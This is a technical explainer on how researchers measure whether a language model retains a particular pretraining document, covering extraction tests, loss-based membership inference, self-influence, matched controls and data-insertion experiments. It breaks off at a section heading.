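# Measuring whether a language model still retains a specific pretraining document

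## What it means for a model to retain a document

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its weights start as random numbers, and it acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, a long training run on an enormous collection of web pages, books, code and news. A single document is a tiny share of that collection, but people often need to know whether the model retains a particular one. A newspaper may have a copyright claim, a patient's record may have leaked onto the web, or a researcher may suspect that the training data included benchmark questions.

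A model retains a document if training on that document caused any lasting difference in the model. Nobody can find such a difference by reading the weights, so a tester has to look for it in the model's behavior. A document can affect behavior in several ways, which need not occur together.

### How a model picks up a document and loses it again

Before training, a tokenizer splits all text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. This is called next-token prediction, and pretraining repeats it on batch after batch of text, sometimes for more than a million steps. Developers save copies of the weights during pretraining, called checkpoints, and a result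 obtained at one checkpoint may not hold at the next.

The probability that a model gives to a whole text *x* of *N* tokens is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn:

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Such products become minute, so testers work with the logarithm. The loss is the negative log-probability, averaged per token:

$$\text{loss}(x) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

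Small differences in per-token probability compound over a passage. If every token of a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.9, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.005. At 0.6 per token, the probability is less than one in a hundred billion. Greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token, would still reproduce both passages exactly, because any token with a probability above 0.5 must be the most probable.

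Every document acts on the same weights. Once a document has gone by, each later batch moves those weights again to lower the loss on other text, and nothing in the procedure holds the old prediction in place. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, wrote the change in loss on a text at one training step as an exact sum. There is one term for each sequence in the batch, one for momentum (the optimizer's running average of past gradients) and one for weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero). Each term has the form

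$$-\lVert \Phi \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert \cos(\Phi, u)$$

where Φ is the gradient of the loss on the text, averaged along the step, and *u* is that term's part of the update. The two lengths measure how sensitive the text's loss is and how far the weights move. The cosine settles the direction: if it is positive the loss on the text falls, if it is negative the loss rises, and near zero the weights change without affecting the text.

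Eichin and colleagues applied this to Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints and training data. Memorized texts with more than five copies in the data had a persistently negative cosine with updates from other data, which suggests that training on other data kept damaging the model's memory of them and the repeated copies kept repairing it. Memorized texts with five copies or fewer had a cosine near zero and needed no such repair. Each group had only 32 texts, and the updates were simulated at saved checkpoints, so this mechanism is plausible but not settled.

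The erosion is easy to observe. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on batches that an otherwise comparable model never saw. The loss on an inserted batch fell sharply, reached its lowest point about 25 steps later, and then rose back to the comparison model's level. That loss is an average over the batch, so the model may have retained some documents better than others. Repetition slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained OLMo-7B on benchmark questions repeated four times. Accuracy on those questions rose by 17 percentage points on average, but 87 per cent of that gain disappeared over the next 13 per cent of the remaining training.

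A drop in score can also be temporary. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes how OLMo 2 1B's recall of some facts collapses while the model learns new ones and then recovers, so a poor score at one checkpoint does not prove that the information is gone.

### Four questions about one news report

Suppose that a pretraining corpus contains this invented report:

> Saltmere, 9 March. The ferry *Orla Finn* struck a sandbank outside Saltmere harbour on Tuesday evening with 143 people aboard. Harbour master Edda Quill closed the port for eleven hours. No one was injured.

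Verbatim extraction tests whether the model can reproduce the text. The tester prompts the model with the opening words and compares its continuation with the original. Eichin and colleagues counted a text as extractable if the first 32 tokens led greedy decoding to produce exactly the next 32. Because a single mismatched token fails this test, small numerical differences between set-ups can change the result. Such differences probably explain why they could not confirm 10 to 20 per cent of the sequences that an earlier study had listed as extractable.

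A model can retain a document in the sense that it finds the text more probable than it would if it had never trained on it. To measure this, a tester computes the model's loss on the text. If the text is a canary, an artificial string planted in the training data on purpose, the tester can compute its exposure, which ranks it among all the alternatives of the same format. Membership inference uses such a score to decide whether the text was in the training data. A tester with only one model can't observe how probable the text would be without training on it, so the tester usually compares it with matched controls, which are texts of the same kind, length and source that were not in training. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a second, reference model, and counts how many fewer bits it takes to encode the text when the trained model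 is available as well as the reference model.

A model could pass a probability test for the ferry report and fail an extraction test. Suppose that after "Harbour master" the model gives "Tom" a probability of 0.5 and "Edda", the name in the report, 0.4. Greedy decoding produces "Tom", so extraction fails, yet 0.4 is far higher than the probability a model not trained on the report would give "Edda". Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) state the general rule in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that failure to extract a text is no evidence that it was absent from training, because a model can encode a text that no prompt reliably brings out.

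One sense of retaining a document is being able to use its content. Knowledge probes test this by asking a question such as "Who shut Saltmere harbour after the ferry ran aground?", by giving the model a reworded sentence to complete, or by training a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, to find the answer there. A model might recite the report from its first sentence and still be unable to answer the question, because it learned the words in one fixed order. Bordt and colleagues review earlier research suggesting that a fact has to occur in many paraphrases before a model can recall it. Conversely, if six other newspapers covered the accident in their own words, the model may name Edda Quill correctly but be unable to reproduce a line of this report.

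Self-influence is the effect of including a document in training on the model's prediction of that same document. Training-data attribution methods, such as influence functions, try to estimate such effects without training the model again. Self-influence can contradict the result of an extraction test. Suppose forty websites ran a news agency's ferry report with small changes, and the model reproduces one of those copies perfectly. It would have done so without training on that copy, because the other thirty-nine would still be in the training data.

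Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured this conflict in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies of a small model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, each on a random half of a set of questions and answers, some of which had near-duplicates in the set. They compared self-influence with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how much the model's answer overlaps with the original.

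| Records | Self-influence (reduction in loss) | Overlap with the original answer (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.410 | 0.070 |
| With near-duplicates | 0.495 | 0.363 |

The unique records changed the model a great deal, but it hardly ever reproduced their text. It reproduced records with near-duplicates far more often, although each one changed the model much less. The experiment further trained an existing model on short records, so the effect sizes will not carry over to pretraining on long documents. The direction still follows, because leaving out one copy keeps its near-duplicates in the training data.

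### Memorizing a text and predicting it

Some of the ferry report is easy to guess. Many accident reports end with "There were no injuries", so any competent model will give that sentence a high probability there. But a model can give "Edda Quill" and "143" a high probability only if its training data contained them.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, express the difference with Bayes' rule. For an opening *p* and a continuation *s*,

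$$P(s \mid p) = P(s) \cdot \frac{P(p \mid s)}{P(p)}$$

The left side can be large because *s* is common everywhere, which makes *P(s)* large, or because *s* belongs with this opening in particular, which makes the fraction large. Only a large fraction suggests memorization. They estimate *P(s)* by putting *s* after many unrelated openings from the training data. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, between 55 and 90 per cent of the sequences that a plain probability threshold would label as memorized were consistent with common text.

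Removing text from the training data and retraining is a more direct check. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that the models completed word for word. They then deleted every exact occurrence of those sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40 per cent of the sequences. When Bordt and Pawelczyk repeated the experiment on a different model, the figure was 74.4 per cent. Software licences and website boilerplate were prominent among the memorized documents they found.

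For every surviving sequence that Liu and colleagues looked up, they found a near-duplicate still in the data. When they deleted anything that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a target, about 1 per cent survived, mostly patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. A model can continue a count by applying a general rule, while completing a passage from a near-copy is better described as memorization of a different document. A tester who asks about one particular file needs to distinguish between these two cases.

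The line between memorizing and predicting is also not sharp. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. Both recite it perfectly, but the German speaker relied less on memory because they could have guessed much of the paragraph beforehand. Memorization in this sense is the amount of the performance that general skill does not account for.

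### Self-influence as the reference meaning

That amount has a formal definition. Feldman introduced it for classifiers in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019): a learning algorithm memorizes an example's label if it predicts the label after training with the example and would be unlikely to do so after training without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, carried the idea over to language models. For a document *x* in a corpus *D*,

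$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\; x \in S}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S \subset D,\; x \notin S}\big[M(A(S), x)\big]$$

*S* is a random subset of the corpus, *A(S)* is the model that the training procedure *A* produces from it, and *M* measures performance on the document *x*. The first term averages over models trained with *x*, and the second over models trained without it. The averages are necessary because training runs also differ by chance, and with a single pair of models those differences would hide the effect of one document.

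Researchers can choose different measures for *M*. Zhang and colleagues used the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. Meeus and colleagues used the loss, with the sign reversed so that a positive score still means the document helped.

Zhang and colleagues scored news articles by how much training on an article improved models' accuracy at predicting its tokens. Unusual text, such as passages in capital letters, scored highest, with one example at 0.65. Reports of particular events came next. A story about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28, meaning that models trained on it predicted about 28 more tokens correctly in every hundred. Template notices about stock options, which differ only in the company and a few numbers, scored below 0.04. The ferry report would probably score close to the Texas story if only one site carried it. These were small models trained for 60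 passes over their data, so a single pass of modern pretraining should leave weaker traces.

Self-influence is the reference meaning of retention because it is the only one of the four measures that compares a model that trained on the document with one that did not, as the definition of retention requires. Subtracting one from the other removes whatever the model could have predicted without training on the document. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same subtraction to define undoing training on a set of examples. The target is a model that never trained on those examples, which may still predict some of them correctly.

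There are two objections to defining retention by self-influence. Morris and colleagues want a definition that depends only on the finished model and the text, since outsiders rarely have anything else. Self-influence is an average over many possible training runs, so it describes the training procedure more than the one checkpoint being tested. Ghosh and colleagues think the baseline is too lenient. They would count a text as memorized only when its loss drops below the lowest value that a model trained without it ever reaches, because above that value the model may still be learning the general pattern. That stricter rule suits a study of overfitting, but retention is about whether the document made a difference, so the right test is to compare models trained with and without it.

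The main limitation of self-influence is that it measures only how training on a document affects the model's performance on that same document. Replacing the second *x* in each term of the formula with another text *x′* gives the document's influence on that text. Zhang and colleagues found two websites' reports of the same ice hockey match, one in the training data and one held back. Training on the first raised accuracy on that report by 0.144 and on the held-back report by 0.067, but self-influence includes only the first increase. The question about who closed Saltmere harbour is also a different text from the Saltmere report, so a model's answer could depend entirely on that report without the effect counting towards the report's self-influence.

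## Setting up documents, copies and controls

A tester who has only a model trained on a document needs a substitute for a model that wasn't, and has to arrange it before measuring anything. This requires deciding which documents to test, how many copies of each to include in the training data, and which texts to compare them with.

### Found documents and inserted documents

One option is to test documents already in the training data, which requires an open corpus (one the developer has published). Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, tested sentences from six well-known novels this way. Infini-gram, a public search index, returns how often an exact sequence of tokens occurs in the corpora of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Pythia.

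The number of copies an index returns is a minimum, because the index misses reprints with curly quotation marks or different line breaks. Searching for a 140-word paragraph typically returns zero even when the book is certainly in the corpus, so Nik Khah searched for sentences of 10 to 16 words. An offline index also returns nothing, so each batch of searches began with the opening sentence of *Pride and Prejudice*, which is certainly in the corpus.

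The bigger problem is that nobody assigned the copy counts. People copy a sentence because it is famous or useful, and famous sentences may be easy to predict for reasons other than the number of copies. Nik Khah found that between 1 and 1,000 copies, a higher count did not make a sentence easier to tell apart from a control by its loss. The difference became strong only above roughly 1,000 copies, and the sentences with that many copies were lines from works like *Hamlet* and the Gettysburg Address, so the effect of the copies can't be separated from the effect of fame.

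A partial remedy is to run the same sentence through two models whose corpora contain it different numbers of times and compare the losses, which cancels most of the sentence's own difficulty. Nik Khah did this for 747 sentences with OLMo-2 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Among sentences from the same novel, the rank correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in loss was −0.08, so extra copies went with very slightly lower loss. Across the six novels it was −0.94, but that correlation rests on only six points and could mean that one model family predicts Melville better than the other does, rather than that the models memorized the text.

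Testers can instead insert documents on purpose, which lets them choose how many copies of each appear in the training data. This requires a training run, and the result describes the tester's model. An insertion experiment therefore can't tell a newspaper whether a commercial model retains its ferry report, but it can show how often a test detects a report that was inserted once in a comparable model's training data. Without that detection rate, a negative result on the commercial model means little.

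### What random assignment makes it possible to conclude

If a tester randomly assigns each document a number of copies, possibly zero, the groups differ only by chance before training. Any later difference in their averages that is too large for chance must then come from the copies. In *Hubble*, for example, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned texts between 0 and 256 copies. The zero-copy group matters most because, without it, a tester could show that sixteen copies affect the model more than four, but not that one copy has any effect.

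The conclusion holds for averages, but nobody can observe what the loss on one particular inserted report would have been in the same run without its copy. A second run that differs only in the inserted documents can approximate this. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) combined such a run with random assignment. They worked on the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training, for which the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) has released the data, the checkpoints and the random seed that fixes the data order. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document of each pair went into training. Using AI2's original run as the control, they then repeated it with the chosen documents replacing about 0.2 per cent of the training chunks.

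Write *L*(*d*) for the average log-probability per token that a model gives to document *d*, with subscript *T* for the run with insertions and *C* for the control run. For *N* pairs the estimated effect is

$$\hat{\tau} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big\{\big[L_T(d_i^{\text{in}}) - L_C(d_i^{\text{in}})\big] - \big[L_T(d_i^{\text{out}}) - L_C(d_i^{\text{out}})\big]\Big\}$$

The first bracket is the inserted document's gain from one run to the other. The second is the gain of its held-back partner, which neither run inserted. Held-back arXiv papers still gained 0.0421 nats per token (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm), probably because the run with insertions had trained on many other arXiv papers. Inserted papers gained a further 0.0232. Comparing the two runs without held-back papers would have overstated the effect of training on a paper by well over a factor of two.

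### Preparing the documents and cleaning the corpus

Test documents should contain details that a model cannot guess, such as a ferry's name and the number of people aboard. Testers either write about invented people and places, as in the fictional-knowledge texts that Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted, or collect real texts written after the corpus was complete. If a language model writes all the invented texts from one template, the held-back controls share much of their wording with the inserted texts, so training on the inserted texts also makes the controls easier to predict.

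Next, the tester has to search the corpus for near-duplicates of every test document, including the controls, even if the corpus has been deduplicated. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) notes that deduplicated corpora still contain near-duplicates, reworded templates and pages with the same content.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a current method for finding near-duplicate documents. The developers split each document into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of *n* tokens, and reduce these to a short MinHash signature. Documents that share many n-grams tend to have similar signatures, so a program can group likely matches without comparing every pair. It then checks most candidates by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. To protect evaluation data, a separate step removes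 any training document that contains at least 30 per cent of a test item's distinct 13-grams.

The ferry report shows why a tester might need more than one of these methods. Suppose a second newspaper ran it with two changes, "outside the harbour" for "outside Saltmere harbour" and "shut the port" for "closed the port". If each word counts as one token, the 34-word report has 22 runs of 13 tokens. Every run includes a changed word, so the 13-gram rule finds no overlap. Edit distance would reveal the copy, since only 2 of the 34 words differ, but only if the first stage selects the pair for comparison. The two versions share 20 of their 40 distinct five-word runs, so a cut-off of 80 per cent overlap would discard the pair.

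Overlap thresholds also have to fit the length of the documents. Banaei and colleagues searched AI2's released training data for verbatim overlaps of at least 40 words and replaced 156 candidates. A 40-word minimum suits scientific papers, but it would miss an exact copy of a 34-word report.

None of these methods finds a paraphrase. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) surveyed the decontamination methods disclosed by seven AI developers, and every method they named compares wording. It also found reworded and translated versions of coding test questions already in circulation. For a document like the ferry report, a quick extra check is to search for rare details, such as "Orla Finn" and "Edda Quill", and read the results.

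The error from missing a near-duplicate depends on which group the document is in. If a control has undetected copies in the training data, the model predicts it better than it otherwise would, and the measured effect shrinks. If a document assigned one copy has forty, the tester attributes the effect of forty exposures to one, though the document's self-influence will be low.

### Holding back matched controls

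Controls should come from the same pool as the inserted documents, with documents assigned to each group at random. Taking controls from after the model's training cutoff is a common shortcut that ensures the model hasn't trained on them, but it also introduces differences in content. If the inserted ferry reports are from 2023 and the controls from 2026, the controls will mention newer ships, prices and officials. They will therefore be harder for the model to predict, whether or not it retains anything from the reports.

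Differences in style do the same. Nik Khah scored a detector by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training text above a random control, where 0.5 is chance. With the same model and the same twelve famous lines as training texts, the AUC rose from 0.83 to 0.94 when the controls changed from lightly edited famous lines to newly composed prose, though the samples are tiny.

Lightly edited versions aren't safe controls either. When Nik Khah replaced one word of a sentence with a near-synonym, the model gave the original a higher probability in over 90 per cent of pairs, by about 0.4 nats per token. The gap was about the same whether the corpus contained one copy of the original or a hundred, so within that range it reflected the original author's choice of words rather than memory.

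Differences in file format can also spoil a comparison. In one group of papers, Banaei and colleagues inserted text taken from LaTeX source files but held back text taken from PDFs. Scores from the control run, which had trained on neither set, separated the two with an AUC of 0.84. When they scored both sets in the same format, the AUC fell to about 0.48. Every tester should score all the documents with a model that trained on none of them, which takes very little work, and fix the groups if their scores already differ.

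Testing more documents doesn't fix a bad control group. Banaei and colleagues took sets of 13 arXiv papers that they had never inserted into the training data and compared them with posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 per cent of trials.

### Inserting copies and saving checkpoints

Training code usually joins documents end to end and cuts the result into sequences of fixed length, often 4,096 tokens, so a cut can fall inside a document. If one sequence ends after "Harbour master" and the next begins with "Edda Quill closed the port", the model is never trained to predict the name from the story of the ferry. It would then fail an extraction test because of the cut, even if it retains each half well. With 4,096-token sequences, randomly placed cuts split about 10 per cent of 400-token documents and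 about half of 2,000-token ones.

Wei and colleagues placed each text in a gap between two documents and kept it whole. Banaei and colleagues started each document at the beginning of a sequence. They note that this probably makes detection easier than for documents in ordinary training data.

Inserted text should replace other text, so that the test and control runs train on the same number of tokens. The tester then has to check what the replaced text contained. Some of the chunks that Banaei and colleagues removed contained the original versions of Wikipedia pages they were testing in edited form, so only the control run trained on those originals.

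It is also worth confirming that the model trained on each copy. OLMo's training code ignores the loss on highly repetitive sequences, and this filter caught 43 of the inserted chunks, so the model never trained on two documents that had only one copy each.

The tester should record the training step at which each copy appears and save a checkpoint just before the first one. Later checkpoints should be close together at first, because the effect of a copy peaks and fades quickly. Banaei and colleagues had a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, so their first measurement after a copy came 495 steps later on average, and they missed the true peak.

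### Resuming from a checkpoint

Few testers can afford to pretrain a model from scratch. Most continue training from a public checkpoint of an open model, which works only if they restore other parts of the training state along with the weights.

The usual optimizer, AdamW, keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares for every weight, and uses them to set the size of each update. If a resumed run loses these averages, its first updates depend on a handful of batches and can be erratic. A run that resumes at the wrong place in the data repeats some batches and skips others, which changes the copy counts.

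The learning rate, which scales every update, normally rises briefly at the start of training and then falls for the rest of it. Restarting this schedule raises the rate again, and that alone makes the model worse. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) reported that models got worse when the rate went back up, even on the dataset they had already been training on, and did not appear to recover. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) found the same for every model whose rate rose again from its minimum. In a retention test, this would look like forgetting because the loss on the inserted documents goes up, although the loss on everything else rises too.

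Resuming training from a checkpoint can itself disturb the model, so the tester can start two branches from the same fully restored checkpoint, one with the documents and one without. Any disturbance from resuming then affects both branches. It also helps to continue the original run for a few hundred steps without insertions and check that the loss matches the published curve.

### Ten experiments in one training run

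Training a model with inserted data is expensive, which is a reason to put several experiments into one run. Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten into a single run of OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which they trained for 100,000 steps on 210 billion tokens. Eight covered benchmark contamination, canaries, the forgetting of single batches, verbatim completion, poisoning, watermarks, mathematical reasoning and the learning of invented facts. The other two inserted data for future research and have no results yet. The ten experiments changed 1.8 per cent of the training tokens. The baseline was AI2's own model, which had the same initial weights and was trained on the same batches in the same order, except for the insertions.

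The models with and without the experiments performed similarly. Validation loss was 2.6100 with the experiments and 2.6088 without them, and accuracy on 10,000 held-out benchmark questions was 55.15 per cent with them and 55.51 per cent without. This doesn't rule out interference, because one experiment could still change another's result without changing these averages.

To check whether the experiments interfered with one another, Bordt and Pawelczyk tested each one separately. For each experiment, they trained a baseline checkpoint for 100 steps with about 1 per cent of the data replaced by that experiment's material, then measured the outcomes of all the experiments. To estimate the noise, they also trained for 2,000 steps with no insertions and recorded how much the scores varied. No experiment changed another's outcome by more than this variation. The method did detect interference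 when they applied it to benchmarks. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points.

The check could not cover the verbatim completion experiment, which depends on certain texts being absent for the whole run, so Bordt and Pawelczyk searched the other experiments' data for those texts. The check also compares whole experiments, so it cannot show whether documents within one experiment affect each other. The gains on held-back arXiv papers in the study by Banaei and colleagues suggest that documents of the same kind do, even when the insertions make up only 0.135 per cent of the tokens. Experiments on unrelated material can reasonably share a run, but a set of similar documents, such as six hundred reports about harbour accidents, needs held-back documents of the same kind as controls.

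This run also produced the forgetting curves, in which the loss on an inserted batch dipped and then returned to the baseline's level. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced one whole batch at each tenth of the run, from step 10,001 to step 90,001, and show the curves for three of these batches. They suspect that the optimizer's momentum explains why the loss reached its lowest point about 25 steps after the insertion.

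The contamination test used questions from seven benchmarks. Bordt and Pawelczyk held back 10,000 questions and added the rest to the training data with their correct answers: 8,000 questions 4 times each, 5,000 12 times, 2,000 36 times and 2,000 144 times. At the end of training, accuracy was about 1 percentage point higher on the questions added 4 times than on the held-back questions, and 19 points higher on those added 144 times.

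Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted another set of questions only early in the run, to see how much of the effect would survive. After roughly 150 billion more tokens, the effect was still statistically significant at 144 copies and at the lowest copy count, but it had disappeared at the counts in between. Forgetting can't explain that pattern, and they suspect that the groups of questions differed to begin with. Even in a careful experiment with thousands of questions, differences between groups can produce an effect as large as that of a few copies.

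All ten experiments also share one random seed. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that even high-level findings can change with the seed. For retention, this matters more for claims about one document than for claims about many. Banaei and colleagues compared two AI2 runs that used the same data in different orders. On documents that neither run had trained on, the difference between the runs averaged almost zero, but its standard deviation across documents was 0.0075 nats per token, a third of the average effect of a single copy (0.0221). Both runs started from the same pretrained checkpoint, so full pretraining runs could differ by more.

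The choice of seed also depends on what the tester wants to measure. Biderman and colleagues distinguish between how an example affected one specific model and what would happen if someone reshuffled the data and trained again. To measure the first, the tester should keep the seed and the data order the same in both runs, while measuring the second requires several seeds.

### A design with 600 documents

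Suppose a tester writes 600 reports of about 400 tokens each and wants to test copy counts of 0, 1, 4 and 16. The tester groups the reports into 150 blocks of four, matched by type, length and loss under the starting checkpoint, then randomly assigns one report in each block to each copy count. This makes 150 × (1 + 4 + 16) = 3,150 insertions, or about 1.26 million tokens.

Two branches continue training from the same public checkpoint for 10,000 steps, at about 2.1 million tokens per step. Only one branch's data includes the reports, and these insertions make up 0.006 per cent of it.

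The tester places the last copy of every report between steps 5,901 and 6,000, and any earlier copies at random between steps 2,001 and 5,900. If all the copies were placed at random between steps 2,000 and 8,000, the last of sixteen copies would fall at about step 7,650 on average, while a single copy would fall at about step 5,000. The sixteen-copy reports would look better retained partly because the model had trained on them more recently. The tester saves checkpoints at steps 2,000, 5,900, 6,000, 6,025, 6,100, 6,500, 7,000, 8,000 and 10,000.

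| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| All four groups at step 2,000 | Whether the groups differed before any insertion |
| 0 copies against 1 copy after step 6,000 | The average effect of a single copy |
| 1, 4 and 16 copies at the same checkpoint | How the effect grows with copies when the last copy is equally recent |
| Reports with 0 copies, in one branch against the other | How far training on similar reports helps with unseen ones |
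| Each group against 0 copies, from step 6,000 to 10,000 | How quickly the effect fades |

Whether 150 blocks are enough depends on the size of the effect. In the study by Banaei and colleagues, the differences between inserted documents and their partners had a standard deviation of 0.0309 nats per token, so 150 pairs would give a standard error of 0.0309/√150, or about 0.0025. The average effect of a single copy in that study, 0.022, would be almost nine standard errors from zero. If it faded to a fifth of that, it would be less than two standard errors from zero, and the tester could easily miss it. Yes-or-no tests such as verbatim extraction are less sensitive. Even if the model reproduces none of the 150 single-copy reports, the true rate could be as high as about 2 per cent.

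The design can't show whether early copies last longer than late ones, because every report gets its last copy at about the same time. It also can't isolate the effect on a particular report. To measure that, the tester could train a third branch in which each report that had no copies gets one and each report that had one copy gets none. Each of those 300 reports would then have one reading with the copy and one without, although a single report's reading would still include noise from the rest of the run.

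## Testing whether the text can be extracted

In the standard extraction test, the tester prompts the model with the first part of a passage (the prefix) and checks whether greedy decoding produces the second part (the suffix) token for token. Researchers call this discoverable extraction, and many developers report its success rate when they release a model.

The procedure grew out of two older definitions. In 2021, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues called a string extractable if any prompt made it the model's most probable output of that length. They acknowledged a loophole, since a prompt can contain the string and ask the model to repeat it. Cooper and colleagues tried this with the openings of Wikipedia articles on a version of OLMo 2 32B that follows instructions. The model correctly repeated 70.1 per cent of the openings from its training data and 70.6 per cent of those from later articles,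 so repeating an opening was not evidence that the model had trained on it.

Carlini and colleagues closed the loophole in 2022 by requiring the prompt to be the text that precedes the string in the training data. Tiwari and Suh (2024) quote their definition in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*: a string is extractable with *k* tokens of context if it follows some *k*-token prefix in the training data and greedy decoding from that prefix produces it. The standard test still uses this definition, which requires no comparison with text from outside the training data.

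### Choosing the lengths, the match rule and the prompts

Testers most often use 50 tokens for the prefix and 50 for the continuation. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier tests with prefixes of up to 500 tokens. On average, a longer prefix makes extraction easier because it leaves less doubt about which text to continue. But Tiwari and Suh found that between 32.7 and 41.5 per cent of individual sequences were easier to extract from a shorter prefix, so a tester who tries only one length will miss some texts.

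Reproducing a longer suffix is stronger evidence that the model retains the text, because a longer suffix is harder to guess, but each extra token is also another chance to fail. When Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on one-token suffixes from Wikipedia articles, greedy decoding was right for 65 per cent of passages from the training data and 58 per cent of passages from later articles. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74 and 0.02 per cent. The ferry report is too short for the usual split. If its dateline and first sentence serve as the prefix, only 14 words remain, and four of those are the stock phrase "No one was injured", which a model could guess without having retained the report.

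An exact-match rule fails a continuation for one wrong comma. A near-match rule accepts any continuation within a set edit distance of the suffix, such as 5 tokens out of 50. It finds more memorized text, but it also counts more lucky guesses, and it can't distinguish a document from a lightly edited copy, such as the second newspaper's version of the ferry report.

A tester can also try many prompts and keep the best result. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization Through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues used a program to search for any string of tokens that makes a model produce the target, and counted the target as memorized if that string was shorter than the target. With a slightly looser rule for success, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous 17-token remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They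 also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training cutoff. The Brunson prompt contained several words of the remark. Searching for prompts also makes success more likely for texts the model never trained on, so the tester has to run the same search on the controls.

### The chance of success in many samples

Greedy decoding gives only a yes or no answer. Most deployed models sample each next token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce the suffix on one attempt and something else on the next. Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability *p<sub>z</sub>* that a single sample reproduces the suffix. A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate *p<sub>z</sub>* without sampling, by running the whole passage through the model once and multiplying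 the probabilities of the suffix tokens.

The chance of at least one success in *n* independent samples is then

$$1 - (1 - p_z)^n$$

and reaching a chance of at least *p* takes

$$n \ge \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

samples. Hayes and colleagues drew 1,000 samples for each of 250 Wikipedia texts and confirmed that the formula matched the observed frequencies.

If each token in a 50-token suffix has a probability of 0.9, one sample has about a 0.5 per cent chance of reproducing the whole suffix, and it takes 446 samples to have a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. With only 20 samples, a tester would fail to extract the suffix about nine times out of ten, although greedy decoding would produce it on the first attempt.

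Greedy decoding is far more fragile when the two most likely candidates for a token have similar probabilities. Suppose one of the fifty tokens is "Edda", with a probability of 0.51, and the other 49 stay at 0.9. The model still reproduces the suffix. At a later checkpoint, "Edda" has fallen to 0.48 and "Tom" has risen to 0.50. The model now outputs "Tom", and the rest of the continuation may also differ from the original, because each token depends on those before it. The test result changes from a perfect match to a failure, although the probability of the suffix has fallen only from 0.0029 to 0.0027, and the number of samples needed for a 90 per cent chance of producing it has risen only from 788 to 837.

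Hayes and colleagues describe a 50-token suffix that Pythia 12B can reproduce through sampling but not through greedy decoding. Greedy decoding produced the first 36 tokens correctly, then diverged because the next correct token was the second most probable. Every remaining correct token would have been the most probable, given the correct text before it. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step reproduced the whole suffix with a probability of 16.2 per cent.

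When a result is close, it can depend on the software. In their prompt-search experiment, Cooper and colleagues found that 11 of 16 runs ended with a prompt that passed when the program checked all the target's tokens at once, but failed when the model generated them one by one. The search stops at the first prompt that works, which often passes by a very small margin, so such reversals should be much rarer in ordinary text.

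Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, which were in Pythia's training data. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of them, while 9.04 per cent were extractable with no limit on the number of samples. The choice of measure can also change which of two models has the higher extraction rate. Pythia 1B had a higher rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B with greedy decoding, but a lower one with sampling, however many samples were drawn.

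Restricting samples to the 40 most probable tokens can hide weak retention. If even one correct token falls outside the top 40, the suffix has a probability of exactly zero, however probable the other correct tokens are. To track a document as the model forgets it, a tester should compute the suffix's probability over the whole vocabulary.

### Adding up near matches

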